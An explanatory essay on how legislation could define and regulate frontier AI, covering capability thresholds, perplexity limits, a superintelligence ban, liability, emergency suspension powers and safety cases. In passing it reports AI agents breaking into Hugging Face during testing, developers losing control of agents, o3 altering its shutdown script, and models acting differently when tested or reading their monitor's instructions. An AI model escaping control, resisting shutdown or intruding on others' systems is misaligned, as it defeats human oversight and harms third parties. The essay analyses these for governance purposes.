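Companies wrote capability thresholds for themselves before legislators took up the idea. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracked.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
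| Cyberattacks | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

A model at High needed adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical needed them during development as well.

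The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set comparable thresholds for weapons. The lower one applied to a model that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them, and the higher one to a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme. Those versions set no formal threshold for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which Anthropic listed for further investigation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

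"Counterfactual" means that the model's help counts only to the extent that people could not have managed without it. Measuring this requires a comparison group. Suppose 5 of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory step using ordinary sources, and 15 of 100 complete it with the model. The model has tripled the success rate, but 85 novices still failed. OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether this increase is "meaningful". A company judging its own model can resolve the doubt by being cautious, but in court a prosecutor and a defendant would each have a good argument about whether the increase qualifies.

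GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out the model reaching that level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began releasing the model two days later, starting with selected organisations. It kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

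The designation therefore changed who could use Astra and for what, and slowed some of the work, but it did not prevent release. OpenAI intended this, since its framework allows the release of a Critical model that has sufficient safeguards. But OpenAI defined the level, decided that Astra had reached it, and judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. A law would have to take at least one of those decisions away from the company.

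### A power to block, or a licence to release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a law in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier of AI". Common Dreams (2026) describes the fifth as mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further, and groups the government's power to block unsafe models with independent testing. Together, these principles make a model's legality depend on measurements of its capability and the strength of its safeguards, so a very capable model would be lawful if its safeguards were strong enough for its capability.

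Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would support them. He said the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would override some state AI laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock quoted Amodei's statement that he intends to make advocating for the five principles one of his top priorities, but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong safety laws. Even if Bullock is right about Anthropic's motives, a legislature could still adopt the principles.

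Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine what a model might do in future. They warn that companies could then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, a capability threshold could be worse than having none, because people would trust a model more after it passed an uninformative test.

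Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. His office's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the act as a way to oversee the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had already called for a law placing independent monitors inside AI companies. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that in October he said he distrusted voluntary promises because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind one that does not.

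A legislature that wants officials to control releases can either give them a power to block a release or require developers to get a licence first. With a power to block, a model is released unless an official acts in time, whereas a licence requirement keeps it inside the company until an official approves it. The choice matters most when test results are inconclusive, because the model is then more likely to be released under a blocking power and delayed under a licence requirement. Licensing had been proposed by 2023, when a framework from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office called for companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" to register with an independent body, on condition that they tested models before deployment and reported incidents. The framework gave GPT-4 as its example of a sophisticated model, but by late 2026 many less advanced developers could match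 it, so the example had become misleading.

Both designs need enough competent officials. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposal to require evaluation before release by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI had not finished by a deadline. The paper concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out.

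Suppose the leading companies release 20 models a year and one team needs six weeks to evaluate each. That is 120 team-weeks, which three teams could manage if the releases were evenly spread. If eight models arrived in the same month, most would reach a 30-day deadline untested. If the law required a licence instead of setting a deadline, the companies would have to wait for the evaluation, which would give them a reason to support a larger budget for the agency.

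### A limit on how well a model predicts text

Capability thresholds written in words leave room for argument, which makes a numerical limit attractive. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", according to Business Standard. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Pachocki proposed an agreement among companies, not a statute, and he set no initial limit or date.

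Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An evaluator looks only at the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If there are N of them, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N).

Suppose the passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying the inverses of these probabilities gives 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the cube root of 64 gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Since a lower score is better, a limit on perplexity would be a floor that developers agreed not to go below.

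Perplexity has advantages over compute as a regulatory target. It expresses a model's prediction error, which falls predictably as training compute rises. It also falls when a developer finds better algorithms or data, improvements that a FLOP count does not reflect. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation throughout training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. A regulator with access to the model could repeat the calculation in an afternoon.

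However, the score depends on the test text. The same model might score 2 on standard contract clauses and 20 on teenagers' text messages. It will also do better on a passage that was in its training data. Any agreement would have to name the text, keep it secret, and replace it if it leaked. A limit set on the old text would not carry over to the new one.

Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model gives the whole passage above the same total probability, 1/64, but its tokeniser cuts the passage into six pieces instead of three. Its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2. That is half the first model's perplexity, though both models predict the passage equally well. Regulators could solve this by measuring bits per character instead of perplexity per token. A probability of 1/64 is 6 bits, because 64 is 2 to the sixth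 power, so if the passage has 12 characters, both models score 0.5 bits per character.

Dangerous skills are a harder problem, because perplexity is an average over everything in the text. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 4 on a test of a million tokens, only 100 of which concern a step in making a pathogen. If the probability it assigns to each of those 100 tokens rises from 1/16 to 1/2, it has learned something important, but its perplexity falls only to about 3.999. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because it rewards a model for completing tasks, not for predicting text, so it can make the model a much better hacker without lowering its perplexity. A commenter in the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* similarly argued that the impact of OpenAI's 2020 model had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard test text.

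A developer could also raise the score on purpose by mixing the model's probabilities half and half with an even spread over 100,000 tokens. This would roughly halve the three probabilities in the first example and raise the perplexity from 4 to about 8. The model would still rank every token in the same order, so if it always chose the likeliest token, it would give the same answers. Regulators would therefore have to measure the model themselves, without such changes, and not accept a score from its developer.

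Pachocki's "other measurements" could fill some of these gaps. Perplexity may work reasonably well as an early warning that a training run is producing a more capable model than before, but it would be a poor test of danger on its own. The proposal also needs a measure of how well people understand and monitor the model, and no established metric exists for that.

### Defining superintelligence in order to ban it

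Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. Penalties this severe make the bill's definition of the AI it covers very important.

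Sanders and Casar have summarised which AI systems their bill covers in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, includes systems that show, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as systems able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

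A court could apply the bill's comparison with humans only after deciding which humans and which domains the bill means. If a hypothetical model were tested on 20 kinds of mental work, for example, the court would have to decide whose performance to compare it with and which of the 20 kinds count.

| Compared with | Model is better at | Model is equal at | "Match or exceed", broad range | "Exceeds", most domains |
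|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 15 | 2 | 17 of 20, probably met | 15 of 20, met |
| A trained professional | 8 | 4 | 12 of 20, probably met | 8 of 20, not met |
| The best person in each field | 2 | 1 | 3 of 20, not met | 2 of 20, not met |

Current models arguably already meet the looser wording if the comparison is with an average adult. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models as expertly solving complex, multistep problems on their own, and Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". They probably do not meet either wording if the comparison is with the best person in each field. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would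 have to decide when improvement across enough tasks became unacceptable. Congress could settle most of this in the text by naming the comparison group, the tasks and the share of them that counts.

The phrase "can easily be modified" stops a developer from escaping the ban by weakening a model in a way that is easy to undo. Courts could probably apply it, since American gun law similarly covers weapons that people can "readily" convert to fire, and judges have looked at the time, tools and skill the conversion takes. An AI model that falls outside the ban at release may fall under it later if somebody finds an easy way to improve it. A developer could then hold a banned system without having changed anything, although the requirement of recklessness should protect one who had no reason to expect the discovery.

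The disempowerment criterion describes the danger most directly but is the hardest to prove. Nobody can test it directly, so a court would have to rely on experts' inferences from simulations and lesser skills. Current chatbots can write a plan to overthrow a government, but the criterion also requires the ability to carry it out, and there is no public evidence that any model has that ability. A prosecutor would probably succeed only when the evidence was overwhelming, and by then it could be too late.

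*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, lists further criteria within the definition: the ability to accelerate AI research, to access secured systems without authorisation, and to continue operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

Current models clearly speed up AI research, since their developers use them to write code. The weakness of this criterion is that a court could easily find it met. Read literally, "accelerate" would cover any programming assistant that saved an AI researcher an hour, so the wording needs to specify how much acceleration is required.

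Unauthorised access is a more familiar legal concept, because American computer crime law has used similar words for decades. AP reports that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so some already meet this criterion too. Ordinary law criminalises the act of breaking in, but a criterion based on the ability to break in would also cover a tool that a bank uses, with permission, to look for weaknesses in its own network.

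An evaluator can test for resistance to shutdown by giving a model a task, telling it to stop, and observing what it does. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes altered the script that was meant to shut it down. Whether that meets the criterion depends on what "shut down" means. Altering a script in a test is much easier than continuing to run after staff disconnect the machines, and a court would need to know which one Congress meant.

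If these three abilities belong to the definition of superintelligence, as Crowell & Moring write, the bill would permanently ban many existing models. Tom's Guide instead describes a separate class of AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which the bill would restrict. The sponsors' summary fits that reading better, because the new department would supervise the "removal" of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, but the "destruction" of superintelligence. The text should be clearer, since two careful readers disagree about whether it restricts a product or forbids it. Montana's speed rule failed in court over a smaller uncertainty, and its penalties were much lighter.

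The sponsors argue that the stakes justify a ban despite such difficulties. Casar says that superintelligence in the wrong hands, or acting on its own, could kill countless people, and Sanders says that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not ease off the accelerator. They can also cite the industry, since AP reports that Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. A permanent ban avoids asking officials to approve each new model, which Westover and Sheffield believe they cannot do competently. But deciding whether a model is superintelligent requires the same kind of test. The ban has an advantage over approval only if the threshold is so far beyond present models that rough evidence is enough, or if the accompanying pause prevents anyone from getting near it.

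Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. The sponsors would respond to foreign competition by seeking international agreements and using export controls. Whether that would work depends mostly on China. Someone who accepts the whole case for a ban could still want Congress to rewrite the definition. The bill remains in committee, and TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

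### Lines that move with the frontier

All the thresholds above are fixed by a skill, a score or a comparison with people. A law can instead cover models according to how far they are behind the best one available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art", and uses this definition to decide whom independent auditors should examine. It recommends a basic level of audit for frontier AI generally, and a more thorough one, with more access to confidential information, for the companies closest to the state of the art.

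A regulator can set the cut-off at the best model's score a year earlier, which requires a scale of performance and a record of the top score. Suppose the best model scores 50 in January 2026 and 60 in January 2027. The cut-off is then 50 in January 2027 and 60 in January 2028, so a model that scores 55 is covered on the first date and exempt on the second, without the legislature amending the law. EU law already has a relative element, since a provider whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

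The regulator has to know what the best model is, but a company may keep that model secret. If the law counts only released models, a leader that withholds its best model keeps the cut-off low, and its competitors remain covered for longer. If the law counts internal models too, competitors cannot tell whether they are covered without information that only the regulator has, so the regulator would have to tell each company.

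A relative definition suits audits because auditors are scarce and the newest models are the least understood. It works badly for a ban, because if the law prohibited the best model, the next one down would become the best and be prohibited too. A relative definition also doesn't measure danger. If the ability to help make a biological weapon appears at a score of 45 on the scale above, a model that scores 48 in January 2027 has that ability but is exempt. The model doesn't become less dangerous when better ones appear, so a law meant to control that ability would still need a fixed threshold.

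## Harm and risk as the test

Even a fixed threshold for a dangerous ability covers models whose developers guard them well and models that nobody will misuse. A law can avoid this by making the harm itself the test. Legislators must then decide whether a court or official should judge the harm after it has happened, when it is about to happen, or from a forecast made long before. Waiting until the harm has happened removes most of the guesswork but gives up the chance to prevent it.

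### Judging harm afterwards

The case for waiting until harm occurs begins with the fact that a general-purpose model has many uses. The same model can help a tenant write to a landlord or a fraudster write to a pensioner. Fraud is already a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses, so a legislature can punish harmful uses and leave model development alone, without defining frontier AI or counting FLOP. This approach also covers small, efficient developers that escape compute, revenue and spending tests, and it doesn't restrict the tenant. Courts have long experience deciding who caused an injury, while few officials have judged whether a new model is dangerous.

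Supporters add that developers know best how to make their products safer. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, took this view of ChatGPT's risks to children. "We leave it to them for the how," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025). "We're interested in the outcome." He thought the state already had plenty of laws it could use: "All antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply."

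OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have argued for releasing AI widely and strengthening society around it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that they compared AI with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, and wrote that "the goal wasn't to stop people from driving." The comparison only partly supports their case, because American car makers must also certify that a car meets federal safety standards before they sell it. Pachocki himself favours some limits on development, including the perplexity limits described above.

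### Banning particular uses

A regulator can enforce a rule about uses without waiting for a victim to sue. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a list of practices outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Some of the bans are fairly easy to apply. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An inspector who finds a call centre running such software on its employees has found a breach, regardless of the model's size.

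The ban on manipulation is much harder to apply. A regulator has to establish four things:

- The system used subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- These materially distorted someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision caused "significant harm" or was reasonably likely to.

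Suppose a companionship app detects when a user is lonely and then offers a €40 subscription. The regulator runs an experiment and finds that 3% of users subscribe when the offer comes at a random time and 9% when it comes at a lonely moment. The timing changed the decision of about six users in every hundred. But the regulator cannot tell from the experiment who those six are or whether the app impaired their judgement, since they may simply have wanted company more. The company can also argue that advertisers have always timed their offers and that €40 is not significant harm.

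Companies may be able to design around other bans. The Act forbids using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits, so a system that also uses one relevant fact about the person's conduct may be lawful. A ban on uses also does little about danger that arises before anybody uses a model. OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and no customer was involved.

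### Making developers pay

Liability makes developers pay for damage instead of forbidding particular conduct. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that a defective product or a dangerous activity caused the injury. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $50 million of expected damage, so a developer that expects to pay for its accidents will buy it, even if regulators don't know the safeguard exists.

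According to Crowell & Moring, two bills in Congress would create new grounds for suing the developers and operators of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, over hacking. They are the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan. A victim might struggle to sue under the main federal law on computer crime, because it concerns people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and OpenAI says that no human directed its agents' actions in July. Some business leaders want new rules too. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one group, Leadership Now Project, has called for AI liability rules and a government power to halt dangerous models.

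State attorneys general have already acted under existing law. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, with claims including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and that OpenAI falsely assured users it was safe. Liability law fits harms of this kind because the victims are identifiable and a court can examine what the chatbot told them.

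California's case is more about risk than harm. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack and other incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other people's systems. The second is that unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance because their potential harm to the community outweighs their social value. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit singles the company out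 over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

If California wins, general law will apply to the development of models as well as their use. Bonta described the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". A judge could then order OpenAI to change its testing before a disaster, which partly answers the complaint that lawsuits come too late. But the judge would have to decide what proper safeguards are for one company, after the conduct in question.

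The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

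The main objection to liability is that some harm is too large or too permanent to compensate. If the developer in the earlier example is worth only $1 billion, it cannot lose more than that in any accident. The $20 million safeguard then saves it an expected $10 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. Liability would also fail after an accident that killed most of the people alive, because nobody would be in a position to sue.

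A legislature could narrow this gap by requiring insurance. Insurers would examine a developer's safeguards and charge more for poor ones, although no insurer could cover the worst disasters. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to account for the uninsurable risk. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage, and the conduct behind it also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster was $100 million, which the court could add to the award.

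Developers would then pay for near misses while courts still existed to enforce payment. But $100 million is ten times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy due process. The jury would also have to agree on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which is a forecast of catastrophic risk that relying on liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

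### Blocking a model when harm is imminent

Anthropic has privately shown members of Congress a draft bill, which appears to be the one Charlie Bullock criticised as too narrow. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government stop a model before it causes harm, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster. A disaster means damage above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

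Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review the developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If the evaluators found that one of the listed risks was imminent, they would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The draft would forbid any other federal agency from suspending a model.

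Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government might have had to persuade a judge before imposing the restrictions, depending on how the clause treats export law. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026.

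The FRONTIER Act combines several of the triggers discussed so far. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and gives more duties to those with higher revenue and spending. The heaviest duties apply to developers that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They would have to hire an independent verifier, a government-licensed outside body that assesses how they handle catastrophic risk. The emergency power covers every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue.

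| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to review by a court |
| Scale of harm | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same, from a single incident |
| Causes that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evading the developer's control | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of a developer or user |
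| Other federal agencies | May not suspend a model | May not restrict one on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk |

The list of causes would affect which risks the law covers. If a model secretly helped someone with a nerve agent, the FRONTIER Act would cover the risk, but Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, would not.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two kinds of emergency order. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without advance notice to the developer if the danger left no time for it. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would have to state the conditions for lifting it. It would expire after 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking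 an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

These limits make the power hard to abuse but also hard to use for long. Covering a model that stayed dangerous for a year would take at least four consecutive final orders, each with its own finding. The officials making the findings would also be busy. The jobs of the official who would advise the Secretary include licensing verifiers, writing rules and reviewing incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

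Trahan is revising the bill and released a new summary on 19 November without the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers but let them regulate how people use AI. The revision would let stronger state laws survive. Lau and colleagues note that it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. The reported changes do not concern the test for an emergency order.

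### Proving that harm is near

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk. But a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. On a literal reading, the Secretary could stop a model because it could foreseeably help somebody build a weapon one day, so the word "imminent" would add almost nothing. A court might instead require the disaster itself to be close.

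American hazardous waste law allows suits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted that the threat must exist now, even though its effects may come later. This test makes sense for a leaking barrel, which will poison the water if nobody acts. It is harder to apply to an AI model, because a disaster usually also requires a person to misuse the model or the model to behave in a way its developer did not intend. Evidence about the model alone may therefore never show that harm is near.

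| What officials know | Why they might act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| In tests, the model gives expert help with a pathogen | The ability exists | Any sign that someone is trying to use it |
| The same, and thieves have copied the model's parameters | Someone wanted the ability | Suspending the developer's own copy does not recover the stolen one |
| The same model is guiding a user who has a laboratory | An attack may be under way | A reason to suspend the model for everybody, if closing one account is enough |
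| Agents have repeatedly escaped from tests and done little damage | The developer cannot reliably control them | Evidence that the next escape will cause more than $1 billion in damage |

The last row is close to what happened in 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident the leading labs have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, criticises the FRONTIER Act because the government could act only on very large dangers, even though developers would have to report a loss of control that did no harm.

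Timing is also a problem. The July attack lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours to report what they had found, so an attack of that length could be over before the Commerce Department heard of it. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order could be faster if someone told the Secretary in time. Both procedures seem better suited to a danger that builds over weeks.

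The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the government act on incidents that have already occurred, so it would not have to prove that harm is imminent. Companies would have to be able to shut down their systems and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that the company does not offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered that breach.

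### Limiting forecast risk

A risk threshold is a stated maximum for the probability and size of harm. It lets a regulator act long before a disaster is near, and it directly addresses the harm the law is meant to prevent. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used such thresholds for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses about one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for severe core damage. Aviation regulators expect any single failure that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour.

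Regulators derived the aviation figure from the past accident rate. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they limited each to a hundredth of the system-failure rate, or one per billion hours.

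Nobody can test an aircraft for billions of hours before it enters service. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and combine the results. Suppose a reactor loses outside electricity once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all power in a year is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

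That is ten times better than the benchmark. But if one outage in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both generators, this adds 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, to the risk, and the plant no longer meets the benchmark. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima did this kind of damage, flooding emergency generators that were meant to back each other up. So even in a mature industry, the result depends on whether engineers thought to include the flood in their calculation.

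The FRONTIER Act's risk test sets no numerical limit on risk. Verifiers would judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and carry a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass. A model with ten times the benefits could carry nearly ten times the risk and still pass. Many people would want a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe, however large the benefits.

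Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest such a limit in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project. They propose that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government regulate based on those estimates. Their example is a rule that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", meaning roughly the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent. They consider this the ideal regime. Their other options mostly limit how companies use computing power and AI in research.

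A risk test gives companies a reason to choose safer designs. A company and its rivals could each lower their assessed risk by switching to an AI design that was safer but ten times less efficient. Officials would not need to know in advance which design was safest. A company with strong evidence of safety could also keep improving its models, which a compute ceiling would prevent.

One per cent a month is a lot of existential risk, however. At that rate, the risk is about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), 45% over five years and 70% over ten. The figure also seems to apply to each company separately. If five companies each ran a risk of just under 1% a month, and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 5% a month and 45% a year. Keeping the total to 1% a year would require a limit of about 0.08% a month for all companies together. Lifland and colleagues offer the figure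 as an illustration and call their proposals tentative, but a bill that copied it could allow these levels of risk.

### Why experience cannot show compliance

A company might argue that its monthly risk of disaster is below 1% because no disaster has happened yet. If the true risk were 1% a month, the chance of seeing no disaster in n months would be 0.99ⁿ. The company would need 299 months without a disaster, or about 25 years, to bring that chance below 5% and be 95% confident that the risk is lower than 1%. In general, ruling out a rate p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p trials without an event, which gives 300 here.

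| Months without a disaster | Highest monthly risk the record cannot rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

After two years without a disaster, a company could rule out only a monthly risk above about 12%. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unrealistic when companies replace their models every few months. Pooling the records of several companies would give more months, but only if their systems were equally risky. Running the experiment would also be reckless, because if the risk were 1% a month, the world would have about a 95% chance of disaster before the 299 months were up.

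Smaller failures happen more often, so they can supply evidence sooner. But a regulator would need to know how many small failures to expect for each large one, and there is no record for AI from which to estimate that ratio. Aviation's parts-based method is not much help yet either, because manufacturers have run thousands of similar generators until they failed, while each frontier model is new and may behave differently if it detects a test.

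### Safety cases

When there are no failure statistics, assessors can ask the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. An assessor then looks for gaps in it. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

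*Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes several claims that a safety case for AI can make, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it tried, and that it would not try. Each claim depends on smaller ones. A developer relying on controls would need to show that its monitoring catches harmful actions, that staff respond in time, and that the test attacks were as clever as any the real model could devise.

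An invented example shows how a number might come out of this. Suppose assessors put the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic in a given month at 5%, the chance that monitoring misses it at 10%, and the chance that its containment then fails at 10%. Multiplying these gives 0.05%, far below the 1% limit. But the argument itself could be wrong, perhaps because the model can read the monitor's instructions. If there is a 5% chance of a mistake like that, and the risk would then be 20%, the total is

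0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.05%.

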